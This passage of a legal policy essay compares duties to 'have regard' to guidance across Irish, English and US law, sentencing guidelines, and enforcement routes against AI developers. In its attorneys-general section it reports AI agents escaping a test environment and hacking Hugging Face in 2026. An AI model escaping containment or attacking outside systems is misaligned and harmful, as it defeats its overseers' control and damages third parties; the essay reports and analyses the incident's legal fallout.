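These principles are much stricter than the Irish test. Meath's councillors knew about the guidelines, but it is hard to see how they considered them with rigour when they zoned the land. The principles still allow some informality. The *Brown* judges refused to make formal impact assessments compulsory. They also found that ministers had shown due regard when they removed Royal Mail from the list. The memorandum recommending the removal never mentioned the duty, but officials had thought about the effect on disabled people.

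In *Bracking* (2013), a minister lost a challenge to her decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people live in their own homes. The Court of Appeal found the public consultation adequate, according to Legal Action Group's *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*. The minister lost because officials had failed to draw her attention to the possible harm to disabled people and to her legal duties. Another summary, *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, records the principle that officials must be "rigorous in both enquiring and reporting" and must not merely tell a minister what she wants to hear. Under such a duty, it would not be enough for a developer's safety researchers to understand a risk if the executive who approved the release had never heard of it.

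The Supreme Court applied the duty to individual cases in *Hotak* (2015), where councils had to decide whether three homeless men were "vulnerable" and so had priority for housing. Lord Neuberger worried that phrases such as "with rigour" could become "formulaic and high-minded mantras", according to the extracts in Legal Action Group's *Hotak, Kanu and Johnson v Southwark LBC and Solihull MBC*. He therefore told officers to "focus very sharply" on whether the applicant had a disability, how serious it was, how it would affect him if he were homeless, and whether it made him vulnerable. Kanu, one of the three men, won his appeal.

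Lord Neuberger also accepted that a conscientious officer who had never heard of the equality duty could very often comply with it. In those cases the duty changes nothing. But he thought that in some other cases it would make an otherwise lawful decision unlawful.

Later rulings kept the focus on substance. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that housing officers do not usually have to spell out their findings under the duty, as Cornerstone Barristers' *Homelessness decisions and the public sector equality duty* (2018) explains. A minister can also show due regard and still go ahead with a policy that carries an obvious risk for disabled people, as the government did with the "bedroom tax", a cut in housing benefit for tenants with spare rooms. The court found that the minister was aware of both the risk and his duties, according to Legal Action Group's *R (MA) v Secretary of State for Work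 and Pensions*.

### Bridges: from considering to investigating

In 2017, South Wales Police began trials of live facial recognition, using software called NeoFace Watch to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Before the trials, the force wrote an initial equality assessment that raised no concerns. Edward Bridges argued that the force had never properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities.

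The lower court saw "an air of unreality" in this claim. Nobody had produced firm evidence that this software was biased, so the court thought the force had no particular reason to look for bias. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal replied that this "put the cart before the horse". The duty was meant to stop a public body from overlooking information it should take into account. If the body lacked that information, it had to take reasonable steps to get it, so its duty to consider the risk of discrimination included a duty to investigate that risk.

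The force offered several substitutes for an investigation, and the Court of Appeal rejected each of them:

- **Human checks.** An officer always reviewed a match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that in any case this did not tell the force whether the software was biased.
- **The force's own figures.** A police constable had analysed 290 alerts and seen no bias. But the force deleted the data of people who triggered no alert, so he could not compare error rates across everyone the cameras had scanned. He was also not a technical expert.
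- **The supplier's assurances.** A manager from the supplier's corporate group stated that the training data held roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. The company would not release the details, which it considered commercially sensitive. The force had obtained this statement only in response to the lawsuit, and could not delegate its duty to the supplier.

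The project's status as a trial did not excuse the force either. The judges thought that getting the information was, if anything, more important before or during a trial. They concluded that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software did not have an unacceptable bias.

The Court of Appeal did not find that the software was biased, and it required only reasonable steps to check. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying question as whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing a government algorithm. Under *Bridges*, much of the burden falls on the public body, because a claimant can win by showing that the body failed to check for bias.

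South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police then had their facial recognition software properly tested by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Its study, published in 2023, found no statistically significant differences by race or sex at the higher match thresholds, but more false matches for black people at lower ones. The police had other reasons to commission such work, including public criticism, so the ruling may not have been the only cause. Even so, the study gave them information that could change how they set the software, which is the kind of result a duty to consider is meant to produce.

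### The United States: detailed review, deferential courts

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Unlike an Irish council, an agency has to write its analysis down, often at great length, so opponents can challenge it in court.

The Supreme Court made clear in *Robertson v Methow Valley* (1989) that the duty under NEPA is procedural. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. A lower court held that the agency needed a complete plan to limit the damage, but the Supreme Court reversed. It explained that NEPA prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, as long as it had first studied the effects properly.

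Opponents of projects still found NEPA a powerful way to stop them. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Schiff and Yates complain that some lower courts let a purely procedural obligation be used to defeat major infrastructure. They are critics of the law, but their complaint is evidence that a duty to consider can affect what people build if opponents can sue and judges read the analysis closely. The duty can delay a project until the developer gives up, whether or not the agency makes a better decision.

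The Supreme Court restrained those lower courts in 2025, when it reversed 8–0 an appeals court decision that had blocked an 88-mile freight railway, as Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope* recounts. The justices held that courts owe "substantial agency deference" when they review such documents, according to Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*. An agency also need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is approving, such as the oil drilling and refining that this railway might encourage. The Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as JD Supra quotes it. American judges now largely let an agency decide how far its inquiry should go, whereas the English judges in *Bridges* pushed a public body to find out more.

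### What moves a court from one test to another

Statutory wording explains part of the difference. Irish law required councils only to have "regard", while English judges inferred a need for rigour from "due regard", and Humphreys accepted that the word "due" makes a duty stricter. But the wording does not explain *Munjaz*, where the judges set a demanding test under provisions that contained neither phrase.

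What a statute tells a body to consider may matter as much as the verb it uses. Meath's councillors had to consider a document, which they could do by reading it. South Wales Police had to consider the need to eliminate discrimination, and they could hardly do that without knowing whether their software discriminated. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider "guidance", so that clause alone would have given a court little reason to order an investigation. A legislature that wanted developers to investigate, as *Bridges* required of the police, could instead require due regard to the need to prevent a model from helping someone make a weapon.

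The weight a court gives guidance also depends on the guidance's status. The judges in *Brown* said a court should ask whether a code has a statutory basis, whether it is meant to bind, and whether Parliament has specified what happens to those who ignore it. They applied the cogent reasons test to a disability code that a minister had approved and laid before Parliament. A departmental "toolkit" of advice had no statutory force and could not create duties. By the same reasoning, a safety code that the AI industry wrote for itself would start with much less weight than one that a public body had consulted on and put before a legislature.

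Judges examine a decision more closely when it threatens important rights. In *Munjaz*, which concerned the solitary confinement of mentally ill people, Lord Bingham linked the intensity of review to the sensitivity of the subject. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal traced the equality duty to the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, which found institutional racism in the police. A risk of mass casualties might justify at least as much scrutiny, but courts are wary of second-guessing technical judgments and hold back when a legislature has given the decision to someone else, such as elected councillors, hospital managers or a specialist agency.

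A duty to give reasons makes these tests easier to enforce, because a challenger can attack reasons that would otherwise stay private. Irish planning law imposes that duty when a council makes a development plan but apparently not when it varies one, which Humphreys suggested parliament might want to reconsider. Under *Munjaz* a body has to produce convincing reasons, but Ashworth gave the judges much of its explanation in witness statements. A body that owes due regard would be unwise to wait until litigation to explain itself, because under the *Brown* principles it cannot meet the duty with reasons it thought of later.

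### What a successful challenger gets

A court that finds a breach usually quashes the decision and leaves the public body to decide again, sometimes with the same result. After *Bracking*, the government reconsidered the Independent Living Fund and again decided to close it. Disabled claimants challenged the new decision in *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* and lost. *Bracking* had given the fund's users more time and a better-informed decision, but the fund closed in 2015.

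Sometimes the challenger gets less than that. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal only declared that the police had broken the law, which the parties agreed was enough, and left each side to pay its own costs. In the United States, an agency that has to redo part of its environmental review may be able to keep its approval in force while it does so. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* notes that the Supreme Court confirmed this in 2025.

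Since 2015 the High Court in England and Wales has also had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different had the body acted lawfully, though it can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. This rule can make duties to consider harder to enforce, because a body that ignored guidance can argue that it would have rejected the guidance anyway. That argument is weaker in a case like *Bridges*, because if the body never investigated, neither it nor the judge knows what it would have found.

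### The outside-testing example under three tests

Whether courts can apply these legal tests to a private company is a separate question. If they can, a court could apply them to the developer that skipped an outside evaluation for biological weapons risk and left a one-line note saying that the evaluation would delay the release.

An Irish judge would probably uphold the decision. The note shows that the head of safety read the recommendation and had a reason for rejecting it. A challenger's best argument would be that saving time is not a proper reason under a law about safety. But delay is a real drawback, and Irish courts let the decision-maker weigh drawbacks unless the result is unreasonable.

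Under *Munjaz* the developer would probably lose. Outside testing delays every model from every developer, so delay does not explain why the recommendation fits this model badly. Ashworth's reasons concerned its own patients. A developer in a comparable position might show that the new model differed little from one outsiders had already tested, and that its own biologists had since run harder tests. It could then win even if many independent experts thought it was wrong.

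Under *Bridges*, a court would focus on what the developer knew rather than on the missing test. If the developer's own qualified staff had tested the model thoroughly for this risk, it might well succeed, because the police in *Bridges* could have checked their software "directly" instead of using an outsider. It would probably fail if it had relied on filters that block dangerous requests, on a low number of past misuse reports, or on assurances from the supplier of a model it had built on. These resemble, respectively, the human checks, the constable's figures and the manufacturer's statement on which the police unsuccessfully relied. Even if a proper investigation found a serious risk, the duty of due regard would not forbid the release.

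If the developer lost under either English test, the court would usually order it to decide again. By then the model would probably have been in use for months. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could withdraw it while reconsidering, but one that had published the model for anyone to download could not get the copies back.

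## Who can enforce a duty to consider against a company

The English judges were able to fault South Wales Police because the force was a public body. Judicial review does not normally reach private companies, but English courts make an exception for private bodies that perform public functions. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, which policed company takeovers although no statute had created it. A developer that trains a model and sells access to it performs no public function in that sense.

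Opponents of a release could instead challenge a public body for failing to act against the developer. But judges give regulators wide discretion over which cases to pursue, and the challenge fails if no regulator has the power to act. A statute that tells developers to consider a safety code therefore has to name an enforcer or give somebody a right to sue. Otherwise, the developer that skipped the outside test for biological risks would face no legal consequence even if it had never read the code.

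### Shareholders

British company law already applies a duty to have regard to private businesses. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, they must have regard to a list of matters, including a decision's long-term consequences and the company's effect on the community and the environment. The list does not mention safety codes, but it is not exhaustive, and Parliament could add them.

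Directors owe this duty to the company, so neighbours, customers and victims cannot sue over a breach. If the board will not sue its own members, a shareholder can bring a "derivative claim" on the company's behalf, but needs the court's permission to continue it.

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity with 27 shares in Shell, sought permission in 2023 to pursue a claim that Shell's directors were mismanaging the financial risk of climate change. Shell had set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, but it had no interim target for absolute emissions from customers' use of its products, and it was still investing in new oil and gas projects. ClientEarth wanted the court to declare the directors in breach of their duties and order them to adopt a strategy that complied. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, the High Court judge Trower (2023) refused permission at the first stage, where an applicant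 only has to show a case that would succeed if unanswered.

Shell broadly accepted that climate change posed material risks to its business, so the dispute was about its response. ClientEarth argued that the directors' general duties implied six more specific ones, such as a duty to give climate risk "appropriate weight" and a duty to rely on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion. Trower rejected this argument. He held that directors decide for themselves how to weigh the matters on the list, and that ClientEarth's approach would have given climate risk an overriding status. A campaigner who argued that a developer had given a safety code too little weight would get the same answer.

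The test for breach of section 172 is also subjective, so a director who honestly but unreasonably believes a decision serves the company has not broken the duty. Irrational conduct can be evidence of bad faith, but Trower held that it is not a breach in itself. This test is even more deferential than the one in the Irish planning cases, where a court can overturn a decision that gave guidance an unreasonable weight. Directors also owe the company reasonable care, which is a partly objective standard, but ClientEarth still had to show that Shell's directors had no reasonable basis for thinking their actions served the company.

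The judge also found the order ClientEarth wanted too imprecise, and he saw no legitimate purpose in a declaration alone, because shareholders could express their views of the directors by voting at a general meeting. He doubted that a charity with so few shares was suing for the benefit of shareholders as a whole. In November 2023 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal.

Shareholder claims would not reach most frontier developers. Google DeepMind, the most prominent one in Britain, belongs to the American company Alphabet. The main operating companies of OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This resembles a duty to consider, but the people affected cannot sue to enforce it. Only shareholders can, and they need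 at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

### Regulators

Charity trustees in England and Wales must have regard to the Charity Commission's guidance on public benefit when it is relevant to a decision they are making. The Commission expects them to be able to show that they knew about the guidance, took it into account and had good reasons for any departure from it. Trustees must also state in their annual report whether they have complied with the duty to have regard to the guidance. The Commission can open an inquiry, demand documents, issue an official warning and, in serious cases of misconduct, remove trustees.

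No reported case appears to show the Commission punishing trustees solely for ignoring this guidance. Its inquiries more often concern missing money, conflicts of interest or harm to the people a charity serves. In the best-known lawsuit about the guidance, the Independent Schools Council, which represents private schools, persuaded a tribunal in 2011 that parts of the guidance on charities that charge fees were wrong in law, and the Commission had to rewrite it. AI companies could similarly challenge a safety code in court once a statute had given it legal standing.

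The closest British model for a duty on AI developers is in the Online Safety Act 2023, because it applies to private technology companies and carries large fines. Under section 22, a social media platform must have "particular regard" to the importance of protecting users' freedom of expression within the law when choosing safety measures. If it departs from the measures in an official code of practice, it must keep a written record of what it did instead and how it took free expression into account. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information and fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

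The fines Ofcom announced in 2025 were for failures such as missing age checks on pornography sites and unanswered information requests, and none was for a breach of section 22. This is partly because a platform that adopts the free-speech safeguards in Ofcom's codes counts as having met the duty. Ofcom's priorities probably matter too. Its main task under the Act is to make platforms remove or restrict harmful material, so it has little reason to pursue companies that remove too much. A regulator for AI safety would have more reason to enforce a duty to consider a safety code, because that duty would serve its main task.

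### Attorneys general

In the United States, lawmakers have relied on state attorneys general. Only the state Attorney General can sue for penalties under California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Outsiders alleged breaches soon after the law took effect in January 2026. In February a watchdog group said that OpenAI had broken the law in how it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that it was "confident in our compliance". In September a watchdog called the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's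 AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither complaint could go to court unless the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, took it up.

Bonta acted after a more serious event in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Bonta still announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*) and sued on 16 November.

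The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. By early December 2026, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

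Florida had also used general law when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including unfair trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. Such claims let a state sue over what a company did and the danger it created. If SB 53 had contained a duty to consider a safety code, Bonta could have added a charge that OpenAI failed to consider it, but that charge would have been a small part of either case.

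Attorneys general have also influenced OpenAI through charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so California and Delaware could scrutinise its plan to restructure in 2025. The California Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that extensive negotiations had "secured concessions", including that safety would be a priority. Under terms announced by Delaware's attorney general, directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This is stronger than a duty to consider, because it also specifies what directors must ignore. But the states could obtain it only because OpenAI wanted them not to oppose its plan, and they have no similar leverage over a developer that was never a charity.

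### Injured people

English law sometimes allows a person to sue for breach of a statutory duty without proving negligence. The House of Lords set out the usual test in *X v Bedfordshire County Council* (1995). The claimant must show that Parliament imposed the duty to protect a limited class of people and intended members of that class to be able to sue. Courts are more likely to find this intention if the statute provides no other means of enforcement. But in *Groves v Lord Wimborne* (1898), a boy who had lost an arm in unfenced factory machinery could sue his employer even though the Factory Act already provided for a fine.

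A bare duty to consider a safety code would rarely pass this test. A code on biological or cyber risks protects the general public, whereas the fencing rule protected factory workers. Courts are also reluctant to award damages under duties that depend heavily on the decision-maker's judgment, which was one reason a homeless man lost his claim against Camden council in *O'Rourke* (1997). If the statute named a regulator or set a fine, judges would probably infer that Parliament intended no other means of enforcement. If it did neither, victims would have a slightly better argument about Parliament's intention but would still face the other objections.

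Parliament has also expressly ruled out such claims. Under section 156 of the Equality Act 2010, a breach of the public sector equality duty gives nobody a private right to sue. In 2013 Parliament removed the right to sue for breach of most health and safety regulations, many of which are far more precise than a duty to consider.

An AI statute could give victims a right to sue, but they would then have to show that the developer would have commissioned the recommended outside test if it had considered the code properly. The developer's executives could testify that they would have rejected the recommendation anyway. Victims would usually do better to sue for negligence and use the code as evidence.

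### Proving what a company considered

Every enforcer needs evidence of what happened inside the company. If the developer in the example had not left even a one-line note, its head of safety could say she had read the code and disagreed with it, and only emails, drafts or a witness could disprove this.

An official who can demand documents may still not receive them. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", a passage that Johnson (2026) also quotes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and no judge has decided who is right. But if Bonta's account is accurate, he had obtained few internal records about a hack that nobody disputes happened. Records of whether anyone at a company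 considered a safety code would probably be harder to get.

In both England and the United States, legal privilege allows a company to withhold confidential communications with its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. A developer could ask its general counsel to run the review of the safety code and then argue that the discussion was privileged. But privilege does not protect the underlying facts, such as whether a test took place. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although the bank had commissioned it through a law firm. The court found that the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons. A developer would have similar trouble withholding a statement of reasons that a statute required it to write.

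Developers can also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to LawAI, xAI considers the forced disclosure an unconstitutional taking of its property.

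Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by having companies send records to officials in confidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that SB 53 does this for summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. The disadvantage is that watchdog groups cannot see the summaries to check them, so enforcement depends on whether officials read them and act.

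Employees may be the best source of evidence about a decision that left no written record. In 2024 OpenAI faced criticism for pressing departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, and Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, traces some of the support for whistleblower laws to that episode. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. However, late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), and the Assembly committee notes that contractors lost their protection. Regulatory Oversight (2025) reports that a whistleblower who sues over retaliation can obtain only an injunction and legal fees, so an engineer who lost a job for revealing that nobody read the safety code would have little financial protection.

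A government outside the United States also faces the problem that most leading Western developers are American. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay, and courts generally do not enforce another country's penalties. In the Shell case, Trower held that English company law places no separate duty on directors to ensure that their company obeys a foreign court's order. A large developer with British staff and customers has more to lose than 4chan, so it would probably cooperate. The EU's AI Act reduces the problem by requiring most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep the technical documentation available to officials.

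### What a statute would need to contain

Existing duties on private organisations supply different parts of an enforcement system.

| Duty | Who can enforce it | Record required | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 172, Companies Act | The company, or shareholders with a court's permission | Large companies publish a yearly statement | No fixed penalty |
| Charity guidance on public benefit | Charity Commission | Yearly statement on compliance | Warning or, for serious misconduct, removal of trustees |
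| Section 22, Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Written reasons when a platform departs from a code | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| SB 53 (follow the company's own framework) | California's Attorney General | Published framework and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |

A duty to consider a safety code would need at least these provisions:

1. **A named enforcer.** It should have technical staff and a way for outsiders to submit complaints. If the statute obliged it to answer them, a complainant could seek judicial review of the answer.
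2. **A duty to record reasons.** Before each major release, the developer would list the recommendations it had rejected, its reasons, the evidence it relied on and the executive who decided. The timing matters because a company can easily invent reasons after an accident.
3. **Access to the record.** The enforcer should receive the unredacted record automatically, or at least be able to demand it by a deadline. A developer based abroad should have a local representative who holds a copy.
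4. **A penalty that does not depend on harm.** Otherwise nobody could act until after an accident. The size matters too. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that its main duties cover.

Access is especially important where the state relies on companies' own judgment. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and public bodies verify their claims. A bare duty to consider would also let developers choose their practices, but would give officials nothing to verify.

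With all these provisions, the developer in the example would have to replace its one-line note with a proper explanation that an official could read, but it could still skip the test. The enforcer could penalise the developer for a missing or false record, but under a plain duty to consider it could not penalise the developer for giving a bad reason.

### Compliance without an enforcer

Defenders of a bare duty to consider can reply that boards obey many laws that nobody enforces. Company lawyers put legal duties on checklists, and directors do not want to admit to a journalist, an insurer or a parliamentary committee that they ignored an official safety code. Steptoe, a law firm that advises companies on SB 53, lists both loss of public goodwill and action by the Attorney General as risks of noncompliance.

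OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face hack gives this reply some support. According to its statement to Boone, OpenAI published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. No court ordered OpenAI to do any of this, but it was by then under investigation or likely to be, so it is hard to tell how much it acted out of fear for its reputation and how much out of fear of the Attorney General.

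The public also knew about the hack. But outsiders do not normally learn whether a company's executives considered a code, and a secret omission cannot hurt the company's reputation. Reputational pressure therefore works best when the law also requires publication, as SB 53 does for safety frameworks.

The reply is most convincing for procedural compliance. Reading a code and recording the discussion costs a frontier developer almost nothing, so even a small risk of embarrassment may persuade it to do both. But delaying a release for an outside test can cost far more, and a company that considers the code and rejects the test can truthfully tell the public that it obeyed the law.

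## What happened when laws switched between considering and following

American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines until 2005, and since then they have only had to consider them. English judges, by contrast, had to have regard to guidelines until 2010 and now must usually follow them. These switches come closest to a direct test of the wording, because researchers can compare what courts did before and after. Parliament has also replaced British duties to have regard to landscapes and wildlife after critics called them too weak, but the evidence on those changes is mostly opinion.

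### How American judges went from following to considering

Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984 because federal judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The Commission wrote guidelines that convert the seriousness of an offence and the offender's criminal record into a range of months in prison. A judge had to choose a sentence within that range unless the case had a feature the Commission had not adequately considered. This rule was closest to "follow unless there is good reason not to" among the five wordings, though few reasons counted as good.

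The change came from *United States v. Booker* (2005), a drug case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court. A jury convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it, which put his sentencing range at 210 to 262 months. The judge then found, without the jury, that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the minimum to 30 years, and the judge imposed that sentence. The Supreme Court held that guidelines which bound judges in this way violated the right to a jury trial.

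The Supreme Court solved the problem by striking the provision that bound judges to the Guidelines range and the one that told appeal courts to review departures from it afresh. That left judges with a duty to consider the range. They "must consult the Guidelines and take them into account", and an appeal court can still overturn an unreasonable sentence.

The Court acted for a constitutional reason, not in response to how judges had behaved, which makes the before-and-after comparison more trustworthy. But it changed the wording and the appeal rules together, and for every federal judge on the same day, so no group of judges stayed under the old rules to serve as a comparison.

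### How often judges stay within the range

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's yearly statistics put about 65% of sentences within the guideline range in fiscal year 2002. In 2003 Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which introduced the strict review on appeal that *Booker* later removed, and the share rose to about 72%. In the first three months after *Booker*, 61.4% of 8,969 sentences were within the range (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2005). The share fell further after *Gall v. United States* (2007), in which the Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer to the sentencing judge. It averaged 53.9% from then until September 2011, according to the Commission's *Booker Report 2012* (2012). The latest figures, in the Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, show that the share reached a low of 41.9% in fiscal 2022 and recovered to 51.5% in fiscal 2025.

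Prosecutors often ask for a sentence below the range, for example to reward a defendant who helped them convict someone else, so such a sentence does not always mean that the judge disagreed with the guidelines. The last column of the table leaves out cases where prosecutors asked for the lower sentence.

| Period | Judges' duty | Appeal courts' approach | Within the range | Below the range without a prosecution request |
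|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2002 | Follow | Deferential | About 65% | Not comparable |
| October 2003 to June 2004 | Follow | Strict | About 72% | 5.2% |
| January to April 2005 | Consider | Reasonableness | 61.4% | 14.4% |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | Consider | Deferential | 53.9% | 17.4% |
| Fiscal 2025 | Consider | Deferential | 51.5% | 18.6% |

The change of wording clearly had an effect. Within months, judges were going below the range on their own initiative almost three times as often. But the strictness of appeal courts seems to have mattered too. In 2002, when the guidelines were binding but appeal courts were lenient, the share of sentences within the range was only a few points higher than just after *Booker*. That share fell again after 2007, although the duty to consider the guidelines had not changed.

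The recovery since 2022 is probably weak evidence of judges' attitudes, because immigration offences made up 38% of the cases in fiscal 2025 and judges sentenced 70% of those within the range. Without immigration cases, the national share sentenced within the range would have been about 40%. For drug trafficking, the share was 29%.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that when judges sentenced below the guideline range, the average reduction stayed near 40% of the guideline minimum from 1996 to 2011, even after judges no longer had to follow the guidelines. The average federal sentence was 49 months both in 1996–2003 and in 2007–2011, though the mix of crimes had changed.

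### Whether judges grew further apart

An average can hide large differences between judges, which the guidelines were meant to reduce. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, measured these differences by comparing judges in the same courthouse. Most federal courthouses assign cases more or less at random, so their judges should see similar defendants. If one judge consistently gives longer sentences, the difference is probably due to the judge rather than the cases.

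Yang matched sentencing records to judges for 636,063 cases from 2000 to 2009. She then dropped courthouses where defendants' age, sex, race, education or family size differed from one judge to another, which left 270,334 cases in 163 courthouses. Her main measure is the extra prison time a defendant gets from a judge one standard deviation harsher than average, or roughly harsher than five in six colleagues. She also measured how much more likely a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average was to go below the range without a prosecution request.

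| Period | Harsher judge: all cases | Harsher judge: cases without a mandatory minimum | Lenient judge: added chance of going below the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow, deferential appeals (2000–2003) | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| Follow, strict appeals (2003–2005) | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| Consider, before *Gall* (2005–2007) | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
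| Consider, after *Gall* (2007–2009) | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

Yang's main finding is that differences between judges doubled, from 2.6 months to 5.3. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and reaches the same conclusion. But less of the increase can be attributed to *Booker* than the main finding implies. In the table, about half of the increase came before 2005, when the guidelines were still binding and appellate review was strictest. And in cases without a mandatory minimum sentence, which Congress sets for certain charges, the gap was about the same after *Gall* as just before *Booker*.

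Prosecutors help to explain this. They decide whether to bring a charge that carries a mandatory minimum, and Yang found signs that their choice depended partly on which judge had the case. Lynch (2019), who interviewed people working in several federal courts, also concluded that the changes after *Booker* came from lawyers on both sides changing their tactics as well as from judges.

The last column is better evidence about the wording, because it counts only departures that the judge initiated. Differences between judges were smallest under binding guidelines with strict review on appeal. They nearly doubled when judges only had to consider the guidelines, and grew again when review became more lenient. Only some judges used the new freedom. Yang cites a study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in Boston, some of whom went below the range in about 16% of cases both before and after *Booker*,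 while others' rates rose to as much as 53%. Boston changed more than most courts, but the pattern suggests that when a duty to consider replaces a duty to follow, the people who stop following the guidance are those who disagreed with it.

Later figures support the same conclusion. Law360 reported on a Commission study of 24 judges in Chicago between 2011 and 2017, in which the harshest and the most lenient were 49.5 percentage points apart relative to the city's average. In fiscal 2025, judges sentenced 75% of offenders within the range in southern Georgia and 12% in northern California. The crimes in those districts differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

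### Why the guidelines still influence sentences

Twenty years after the guidelines stopped being binding, about half of all sentences still fall within the ranges they recommend. Child pornography cases suggest that the guidelines influence even judges who reject them. Between 1996–2003 and 2007–2011, the average guideline minimum for people who possessed or shared such material rose from 36 months to 115, according to the Commission. Judges came to give sentences below the range on their own initiative more often than sentences within it. The average sentence still nearly tripled, from 34 months to 93. The guidelines were not the only cause, because offences had become more serious and Congress had raised the penalties. But judges who thought the recommended sentence too long seem to have reduced it rather than ignored it.

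One explanation is anchoring, the effect of a starting number on a later judgment, since a judge has to work out the range before deciding anything else. Mark Bennett, a federal trial judge, argues that the range anchors sentences without judges noticing, and proposes showing them other figures to counteract it.

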